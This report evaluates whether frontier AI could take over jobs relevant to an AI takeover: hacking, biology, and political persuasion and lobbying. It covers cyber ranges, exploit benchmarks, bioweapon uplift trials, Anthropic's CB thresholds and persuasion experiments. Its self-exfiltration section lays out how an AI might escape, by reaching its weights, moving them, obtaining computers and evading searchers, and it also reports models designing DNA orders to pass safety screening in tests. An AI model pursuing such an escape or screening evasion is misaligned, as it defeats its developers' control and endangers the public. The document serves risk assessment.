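GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, or about $11 an hour, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. (The five hours in that headline was the fastest run.)

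In May, early users of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 still found that people had to direct the models and check their work, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). On AISI's Zero Energy range, the models worked without human help. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

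The test was easier than a real break-in. Zero Energy ran automated protection software on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse, along with a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

The models also had a head start. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's explanation that a configuration error gave them more access to internal systems than it had intended. AISI plans to test future models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. The 23 successes show how reliably these models beat one network, but not how many other networks they could beat.

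In other respects the result may understate what the models can do. AISI calls it "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and thinks bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve on it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said Zero Energy may be more secure than many live business networks. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK business networks on their own, but he did not take the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team.

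The evidence that AI can do the technical work of an intrusion is now strong, but none of these tests shows whether it could do that work while people were trying to catch it.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker targeting well-maintained software may need a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. Finding such a flaw and writing a working exploit for it are different skills, and AI's progress has been easier to establish in one than in the other.

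When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it described a leap in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some observers had seen no difference between the two models, partly because they used results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on many of the older benchmarks.

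The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organizations that maintain important software through Project Glasswing. The first members included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*. Across 21 notable organizations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers.

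But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and a search that well funded might have found many of the same flaws with an older model. The company AISLE reported that even some small models with freely downloadable weights could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program, had already used several AI scanners on it before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models had been too, so the size of the gain was unclear. It saw more of an advantage in judging which flaws were serious and in raising fewer false alarms, to which ARTEMIS had lost many findings.

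GPT-6 Astra has since gone further on exploitation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results from runs without the safeguards of the public version:

| Benchmark | What it contains | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitGym | 898 known flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs | 42.4% | 30.3% |
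| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | 20 recent, serious V8 flaws | 39.0% | 5.5% |

ExploitGym counts a success only if the model can run code of its own choosing, and its creators told Epoch that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow this in the default setup. On that estimate, Astra's score of 42.4% means it exploited about 61% to 71% of the flaws it could have.

The drop from 100% to 39% is harder to interpret. OpenAI built the newer set because models might have seen the older flaws in training, which could explain part of the drop. But ExploitBench uses flaws that were known or strongly suspected to be fully exploitable, while some of the recent ones may not be. Sol's 5.5% is also too low, because the benchmark's turn limit cut its attempts short. With fewer limits it scored 11.5%, so Astra's score on recent flaws is three to four times Sol's rather than seven times. During this evaluation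 Astra also found and used two zero-days, which OpenAI said it was disclosing to the software's maintainers.

The security company Irregular tested Astra on real software and hardware without planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither solved any in the top tier, "Elite". Yet OpenAI reports that in expert-led tests Astra used zero-days to run its own code in hardened browsers. OpenAI classes the model as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level at which a model can attack hardened targets without human help. These findings are compatible, because a model can beat some hardened targets and still fail against the hardest ones a specialist company can set up.

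Public users see much less of this skill. The released version of Astra refuses to write exploits, although OpenAI planned to loosen this restriction for vetted defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had already made for these defenders, responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work, while GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5%. A response isn't necessarily a successful one, but Sol responded to so few requests that a test of the public version would reveal little about its skill.

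### Self-exfiltration

A break-in matters most for a takeover if the AI uses it to escape. To exfiltrate itself, the AI has to reach its weights, move them out, obtain computers to run on, and keep operating there.

Reaching the weights is the step that penetration testing exercises directly, since it means getting into the best-protected area of a company's network. Zero Energy comes close to this because its target is in the research domain of a research company. The accidental head start weakens the test as evidence about an outside hacker, but it matters less here because a model working inside its developer's systems may already have some internal access. However, a leading AI developer presumably guards its weights better than Zero Energy guarded its research systems, and employs people to watch for intruders.

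Penetration testing only partly covers moving the weights. In the university trial, taking data was one way to show that a flaw was real. But a small sample is enough to convince a client, and the weights of a leading model are an enormous amount of data. Zero Energy didn't test this step, because the models' task was to recover an administrator's credential and AISI ran the test with the internet switched off.

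An AI could obtain computers by paying for them, if it can earn enough money, or by breaking into someone else's. Breaking in takes a penetration tester's skills, but most machines on an ordinary network, such as office computers and embedded devices, don't have the chips to run a leading model. Running the model on suitable machines takes the skills of engineers who operate AI systems, which a hacker might not have.

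Staying in operation is the part of an escape that least resembles penetration testing. A penetration test ends on an agreed date, but an escaped model would have to keep its computers running for months while people looked for it. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted less than two days.

RepliBench (2025) tests parts of this process. The highest score that TakeOverBench lists for it is 68%, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. A score for separate parts can also give too favorable an impression of the whole. If a model had a 68% chance of succeeding at each of the four parts, independently of the others, its chance of getting through all of them would be 0.68⁴, or about 21%. (This only illustrates the arithmetic, because a benchmark score isn't the probability of a successful escape, and a model might get more than one try.)

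AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers two years of tests. Computer Weekly reports that AISI found early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments, and saw no harmful or spontaneous behavior of this kind in the models it tested. Both that report and the RepliBench score predate Mythos Preview and Astra. Zero Energy is much more recent but is relevant only to reaching the weights. An AI that fully replaced a penetration tester would therefore have the skills for the first part of an escape and some of those for the next two, but its work would give little evidence of whether it had the skills for the last.

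### Whether defenders benefit first

A common objection is that defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers find them. Defenders have had some success. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that models including Mythos Preview did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. AISI spent two weeks using AI to look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, on joint work with the NCSC, says that AI could also help detect intruders and automate the response to them.

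Defenders also get a head start, because developers can give them a strong model before most other people have anything as good. AISI found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards, were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models on cyber tests. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

Whether this is enough depends partly on whether software runs out of flaws to find. The curl result suggests that it might, since repeated searches had left almost nothing for Mythos Preview to find. Chrome suggests otherwise. It is also among the most closely studied programs in the world, but its developers release new code all the time, and Astra found two zero-days in it during a test of something else. Fixing flaws is also slower than finding them. Haigh advises organizations to install patches within hours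 instead of days and to disconnect old systems that they can't patch or monitor, but many will do neither.

The head start also depends on attackers having weaker models than defenders. That is a fair assumption about criminals, but it fails for self-exfiltration, where the attacker is the newest model itself and its developer has only older models to help harden the company's systems beforehand. GPT-5.6 Sol never found a way through the Zero Energy network, so a company that had relied on Sol to check it might have thought it safe. But both versions of Astra got through every time they finished a run.

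## Biological research jobs and biological weapons

A hacker can do the whole job at a keyboard, but a biologist can't. Someone has to grow the cells, measure out the liquids and notice when a culture looks wrong. The claim that AI can automate biological research could refer to three kinds of work, and AI is much further along in some than in others:

- answering questions and planning, such as working out why an experiment failed and what to try next, which employers pay microbiologists, biochemists and medical scientists to do
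- design at a computer, such as predicting what a stretch of DNA will do, which is the job of computational biologists (O*NET calls them bioinformatics scientists)
- laboratory work, which falls mostly to biological technicians and junior researchers

Making a biological weapon would take planning and laboratory work, but little design unless the pathogen were new. An AI without hands could do much of a senior scientist's job but very little of a technician's, so it would need people or robots to do the laboratory work.

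### Answering questions and planning experiments

The best-known benchmark for this work is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virology experts wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, 172 of which include images, and the test excludes explicitly hazardous material. Each question gives a set of statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones, so guessing seldom works.

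*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result in which the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialties. The experts averaged 22.1%, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives much higher scores for newer models: 59% for Mythos 5, 58% for Mythos 5.1 and 55% for Opus 5. The order of the models means little, since Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on an older version of the testing software, but the gap between models and experts is too large to be explained by a change in software. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and couldn't consult colleagues, which a virologist would do at work.

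AI can also give beginners some of this ability. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology various computer-based problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, the beginners with AI outscored the experts. The models often did better alone than the beginners did with their help, which suggests that the beginners did not get the best results the models could produce.

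Musheno reports that the UK's AISI found non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those without AI. Odds are not probabilities, so if 10% of the people without AI had succeeded, the success rate with AI would be about 34%. The study assessed written protocols and did not require anyone to carry them out.

### Designing at a computer

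*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi et al., 2026) tests AI agents on practical tasks that need both biology and programming. It compares eight frontier models with human experts who had a PhD or equivalent industry experience, plus at least two years of Python programming. The experts had up to five hours for each task and earned $200 for each one they finished. On a task that involved designing pieces of DNA to fit together into a longer sequence, the experts averaged 33%. After correction for refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score in every run, but it refused more than half of the samples.

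Some of the experts' mistakes were in their code, not their biology. Their low scores therefore partly reflect how few people are good at both, and an employer might give the work to two people. The models' advantage is still real, because an AI with both skills doesn't need to find a second specialist and explain the problem.

Another of Anthropic's tests resembles a job trial. Since 2018, Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, has given a sequence-design problem to 57 people from the top of the US labor market for machine learning in biology. They get measurements for a set of RNA sequences, predict the results for others, and then design new sequences that score as high as possible. The humans spent at most two to three hours on it, and Mythos 5.1 had a similar limit. On average, the model beat the 90th-percentile human at prediction and the 75th-percentile human at design, and one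 of its eight attempts at prediction beat every human. The sequences are unpublished, so the model can't have memorized the answers.

Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 matches the best people in the US labor market at this kind of design. A model would need to pass this test to be able to design dangerous biology, but passing isn't enough, so Anthropic treats the test as an early indicator of that ability. BusinessToday's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 has since correctly predicted the structures of 28 of 34 virus protein shells.

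Designs still have to work outside the computer. In August 2026, as Musheno describes, researchers used specialized AI models to generate thousands of complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They had nearly 300 made and tested, and 16 of those, or about 5%, produced working viruses. This was a striking result for AI design, but it took expert researchers, software to filter the candidates and a lot of laboratory screening, which was the only way to tell which genomes worked.

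### Doing the laboratory work

The best evidence on beginners in a real laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomized trial held between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. Participants received training only in safety and how to use AI, and they had to work out for themselves which materials to ask for.

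Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference just missed statistical significance.

AI may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI raises the success rate on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the success rate, to 2.62. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The data therefore fit a modest benefit and make a very large one unlikely for beginners using mid-2025 models.

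How participants used the models also matters, since about 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to look at. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show a technique that text only describes. The models also gave people the wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the core tasks. These errors may now be less common, because *ABC-Bench* found later models very good at a related design task, but no comparable trial with late-2026 models is available to confirm this.

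Robots can do some of the work that beginners found hard. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write programs for a robot that moves small amounts of liquid between containers. The model saw the robot's work surface through a webcam, calculated the volumes and wrote the code to join pieces of DNA. When the code failed to load, a human assistant pasted in the error message and asked for a new version. Sequencing confirmed that all three experiments produced the intended DNA.

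That is a real laboratory result from a model that is now old, but it covers only one well-documented procedure. The assistant set up the materials and told the model where they were. A robot like this one replaces a technician's manual work for one step of the day. Someone still has to unpack deliveries, restock the machine and deal with spills.

### The argument from tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to put into words, such as how a healthy culture looks or how hard to shake a flask. People usually learn it by working beside someone who has it. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that a lack of this know-how, and of organizations where people could share it, limited past weapons programs more than any lack of materials or scientific papers.

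The Soviet Union produced biological weapons with money, thousands of scientists and decades of work. But written instructions weren't enough to move production from one site to another, so experienced people had to come and help. Secrecy made this harder by keeping specialists from talking to each other. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, university-trained scientists and no rules to slow it down, but its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s failed. Its members worked in secret, partly outside their specialties, and without colleagues who had done the work before.

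If Ouagrham-Gormley is right, an AI with all the knowledge in published papers still lacks much of what a weapons program needs. The usual reply is that technology can supply the missing know-how in other ways. A robot measures liquids the same way each time. A model that processes camera images could alert a worker that a culture looks unhealthy, roughly as an experienced colleague would. Some companies also run laboratories that customers direct over the internet without handling the equipment themselves.

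Hong and colleagues' trial partly supports both sides. They had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the beginners without AI managed it. So at least one supposedly tacit skill was fairly easy to learn from the internet. But very few participants completed the whole sequence, even with AI. The tasks were also separate, simpler than real work, and done in a laboratory someone else had equipped.

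Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secrecy hurt human programs when each specialist knew only a fragment of the work. Copies of an AI could avoid this among themselves by sharing complete notes on every experiment. But a hired technician who doesn't know what the work is for still couldn't tell which oddities are worth reporting. An AI hiding its purpose would have to choose between telling its workers enough to do the job well and telling them so little that they don't become suspicious.

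This evidence is a strong reason to doubt that a model with a high virology score could already run a weapons program. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a model connected to a good automated laboratory could, and it doesn't show that tacit knowledge will remain a barrier. Testing whether such a laboratory overcomes that barrier would require a long project in which an AI directs the physical work from start to finish and has to recover from its own failures. *ABC-Bench* covers a small part of this with its three robot experiments.

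### Helping a novice, helping an expert and being in charge

Most of the trials measure how much AI helps a person, which depends on the person's training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, since they can ask better questions and judge the answers. It adds that experts may use AI to move into neighboring fields.

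Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 are consistent with this. In one exercise, five biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models and had 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The plant disease specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. With only five teams, the result is suggestive at most.

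In other exercises, experts in biological and chemical defense tried to plan attacks with the model's help. They rated most of the resulting scenarios as feasible, though they were judging plans they had helped make. Scientifically trained fellows at Anthropic who were not weapons specialists also tried, but their plans were rated only marginally feasible because of large gaps in the laboratory and practical details. The biology experts gave the model's help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in adjacent fields. No expert rated it as equal to a world-leading specialist.

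The model made mistakes that only a knowledgeable user would catch. Some of its numbers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and others were guesses. It told users that practical obstacles were not a problem, then readily changed its plan when they challenged it. It also tended to accept the user's framing of a question, so its answers were weak when the question was poor.

In a takeover scenario, unlike the other two cases, the AI would make the decisions and people or robots would carry them out. Nobody has tested this arrangement thoroughly, so the evidence has to come from those other cases. The AI would have an advantage over the beginners in Zhang and colleagues' study, who often did worse with the models than the models could do alone. It could also hire an experienced technician, whereas the participants in Hong and colleagues' study had to learn everything from scratch. But an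 AI in charge would have no expert above it to catch the tenfold errors. A technician might notice that a quantity looked odd, but might also realize what the project was.

So results from novices probably understate what an AI could do through skilled workers, and results from experts overstate what it could do without supervision. How much each matters depends on whether newer models check their own work better, so the weaknesses in judgment are at least as important to track as the benchmark scores.

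### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then use known kinds of weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind of weapon, from design to use.

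Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It reports only modest differences between the model and Mythos 5.1, which had been weak at producing new ideas and at strategic judgment. Treating a model as CB-1 is a precaution. Anthropic applied the protections to Mythos 5.1 even though it said it was hard to be fully confident whether that model had crossed the threshold.

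In November Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes results from an exercise in which teams used the model to work on problems including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that someone without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 16 people in the virus exercise, 13 said they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours without the model. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so what the teams produced mostly wouldn't have worked.

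Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic doesn't explain what result would have changed it. He also doubts that such gradual comparisons would give warning of a sudden jump. In an earlier post, *Claude Opus 4.8*, he objected to the threshold, which had once covered significant help to threat actors in general. Anthropic narrowed it to replacing world-leading specialists, which assumes that a lack of such people is the only obstacle that matters. MCNAIR, in an outside review, pointed out that the newest automated test Anthropic used for CB-2 dated from May 2026, and that most of the evidence came from exercises that need a lot of human labor.

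These are fair criticisms of how the line is drawn, but they don't show that Mythos 5.2 has crossed it. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes adding levels between CB-1 and CB-2, based on which obstacles a model removes. Anthropic already does something like this informally, since it put extra restrictions on Mythos 5 and its successors without saying they had reached CB-2.

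Neither threshold is equivalent to being able to replace a biologist. CB-1 is about helping other people, so a model could reach it without being able to do a research job. CB-2 requires matching a handful of the world's best specialists. The great majority of paid biologists work on ordinary problems using established techniques, so an AI could replace them without reaching CB-2.

As with hacking, tests of a public model can understate its skill in biology. Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of Anthropic's newest model, blocks most biology research tasks and redirects them to the older Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Vetted organizations can use Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions.

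### What the research job leaves out

Research biologists usually work with small quantities and stop when the result is clear. Producing something in bulk at consistent quality is a separate occupation. Drug companies employ process engineers and plant operators for it, and a method that works in a flask often fails in a tank. An AI that had replaced every research biologist might still be unable to run a factory. Quantity would matter less for a contagious disease, since it could spread by itself. But the maker would have to know that it spreads between people, and no lawful research job includes finding that out.

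Delivering a biological weapon has no civilian counterpart, since researchers work to keep pathogens inside the laboratory. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold includes delivery, and in that respect it describes what a weapon requires better than any list of a biologist's tasks. Someone would also have to buy the equipment and hire the workers, which are separate jobs.

Research biologists also get little practice at obtaining things that suppliers don't want to sell them. Many order custom DNA from companies that screen orders for sequences from dangerous organisms and may check who the customer is. Unlike a university scientist, an AI acting in secret would have no institution to vouch for its purchase.

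One task in *ABC-Bench* tests whether a model can design an order that passes such screening. The models did worst on this task, apparently because there is no published procedure to follow, but every model that answered still did better than the median expert. Several recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic recognized the question's purpose and refused it entirely, even though Liu and colleagues had worded it to hide that purpose.

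Anthropic uses a similar test with ten pathogens. With its safeguards removed, Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one of them. The company plans to drop the test because it now doubts that a passing design would work in biology. The scores are poor evidence either way, since a design can get through the screening software and still be useless, and some designs that might work would fail the test.

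Screening also has gaps. The US government's screening framework was due for an update in August 2025, but Musheno reports that the new version is still unfinished. He wants it to cover both public and private laboratories. Governments could strengthen screening more directly than any other obstacle outside the biologist's job, and it would work against an AI acting for itself as well as against people using one.

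## Lobbying, public relations and political consulting

Clients pay lobbyists, public relations agencies and political consultants for persuasion, access, or drafts and information. Campaign consultants and PR specialists try to change minds with advertisements, text messages, phone calls and home visits. Access means a meeting with a decision-maker, or at least a returned call. Drafts and information include briefings, speeches, proposed amendments to a bill and letters for supporters to send.

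An AI that took over these jobs would write well, and in experiments AI already persuades people better than professionals do. Access is harder for an AI to acquire. Becoming better at the work isn't enough, because access depends on who is willing to take its calls.

### Persuasion experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the biggest study of AI persuasion. It appeared as a preprint in July 2025 and later in *Science*. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model.

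The models persuaded people mostly with facts, or what looked like facts. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, while special training added more. The researchers trained a model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would persuade best, and used it to choose the replies of a small open-weight model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of GPT-4o, so a model doesn't have to be at the frontier to be highly persuasive.

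Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o focused on facts, the share of accurate claims dropped from 78% to 62%. Telling one model to make things up produced more false claims but didn't make it more persuasive, which suggests that the errors were a by-product of making so many claims and not the cause of the persuasion.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to AFP's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), about one in 25 American participants changed how they said they would vote, as did roughly one in 10 Canadians and Poles. Scientific American reports that the largest shift came among 500 people discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics.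 This may be because most voters have probably thought less about psychedelics than about Donald Trump.

Neither study compared AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared it with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a chat about a non-political topic, while talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7.

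The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. This is a reason for caution in applying the result to lobbying, much of which happens in face-to-face conversation, where nobody can deliver words that quickly.

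The next table gives the main results on opinions. The American figures for the Lin study come from CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* and AFP.

| Study | Participants | Immediate effect, in points out of 100 | Effect later | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | 76,977 in the UK | 9.4 on average | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect left after a month | 81% of claims accurate |
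| Hause Lin and colleagues, US election | 2,306 | Trump supporters moved 3.9 toward Harris; Harris supporters moved 2.3 toward Trump | About a third left after a month | Mostly accurate, with more errors in favor of right-leaning candidates |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | 6,923, including the charity test | AI 12.9, humans 7.3 | AI 1.9, humans 0.4, after 5 to 10 months | Some models more accurate than the humans, others far less |

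(The last row's effects are for the participants who answered the follow-up survey.)

Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures, and the fact-heavy approach got the fewest. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already agreed with the cause. Signing a petition takes very little effort, so the result may not extend to actions that require more effort or courage.

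### From experiments to elections

Human campaigners are a low baseline for judging AI persuasion. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined the results of 49 field experiments on methods such as mail, phone calls and canvassing. Their best estimate of the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Contacting voters early had some persuasive effect when measured immediately, but it had faded by election day, and the same methods usually stopped working close to the election.

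So an AI could completely replace a campaign consultant and gain very little power over general elections, because the consultant had very little. Campaigns still pay for persuasion, perhaps because a tiny effect could decide a close race and they seldom measure whether the persuasion works. The finding is an average and doesn't cover everything consultants do. For example, persuasion is a separate job from getting existing supporters to vote, and the petition results suggest that AI might be good at getting them to vote.

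AI might also persuade voters better than the methods in those 49 experiments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that frontier models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. But survey participants are paid for their attention, so the results may not carry over to voters in a real campaign.

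Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million voters whom it had identified as undecided. Just over 10,000 of them, or about 0.9%, replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). If one in 25 of those who replied changed their vote, as in the American experiment, the texts changed about 400 votes in a race the candidate won easily. In the midterm campaigns, CBS News reports, one Democratic firm got 35,000 conversations from 3 million texts, or 1.2%.

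The same firm says that 10% to 20% of the few people who reply keep talking for an hour or more, several times longer than the conversations in the experiments. One woman told the bot a story about her parents' racism that she said she had never told anyone. But all these figures are about replies, and nobody appears to have published a field experiment that measures AI's effect on votes cast.

A recent field experiment without AI gives reason to doubt that survey results carry over to real campaigns. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* describes how Kousser and colleagues studied roughly 148,000 conservative voters around Houston who were likely to distrust election officials. The researchers sent half of these voters videos, texts, television spots, online advertisements and postcards about the laws that protect Texas elections.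 The campaign did not increase their trust.

For campaigns that use chatbots to persuade voters, cost is a smaller obstacle than finding enough people willing to talk to a chatbot. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an estimate of $48 to $75 per voter for persuasion by chatbot, compared with $100 for traditional methods. But the same research found that traditional methods are currently easier to scale up.

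### Access

Lobbyists' income gives some idea of what access is worth. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the revenue these lobbyists generated fell by 24%. The drop was immediate and lasting, and larger if the senator had been senior or had sat on powerful committees. The lobbyists were still as good at analyzing bills and writing memos, but they had lost a connection that clients were paying for.

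The 24% figure measures the loss of a single connection, so it does not show that access makes up 24% of the job and skill the other 76%. A former Senate aide usually knows other senators and their staff too, and keeps those contacts when one senator leaves. All of a lobbyist's connections together are therefore probably worth more. But clients may hire former aides specifically for whom they know, in which case the figure would be too high for lobbyists in general.

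Money can buy some access to officials. In a field experiment that Kalla and Broockman published in 2016, a political organization asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. All the members were campaign donors, but the organization disclosed this in only some of the requests. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors. An AI with money might therefore be able to arrange meetings, but it would need people to attend them.

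An AI starts out without a lobbyist's connections, such as a former boss in the Senate or people who owe it favors. It could try to earn trust as an honest lobbyist does, by giving officials accurate information year after year. But AI companies replace their models every few months, and officials would have to decide whether to trust a new model as they had trusted the old one.

Automation could make human contacts more valuable. Legislators have limited time, and a well-argued brief now helps an interest group stand out. Once every group can produce an excellent brief for a few dollars, a group will need something else to stand out, such as a call from a legislator's old colleague.

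### Drafts and comments

Written material can reach officials without a meeting, and in one case AI-generated comments may have affected a decision. In June 2025, the board that regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in Southern California voted 7–5 against rules to phase out gas water heaters and furnaces, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules. The Los Angeles Times later found from public records that the comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for "grassroots advocacy".

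It is unclear whether the comments changed the result. The newspaper wrote that they "may have swayed" the agency, and an agency spokesperson told Canary Media, for *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*, that the number was unusually high. But according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*, board members cited the cost to property owners and manufacturers and the strain on the electric grid, which could have worried them even without the emails. Nobody has shown that the comments influenced any board member, though the rules would have passed if two of the seven opponents had switched sides.

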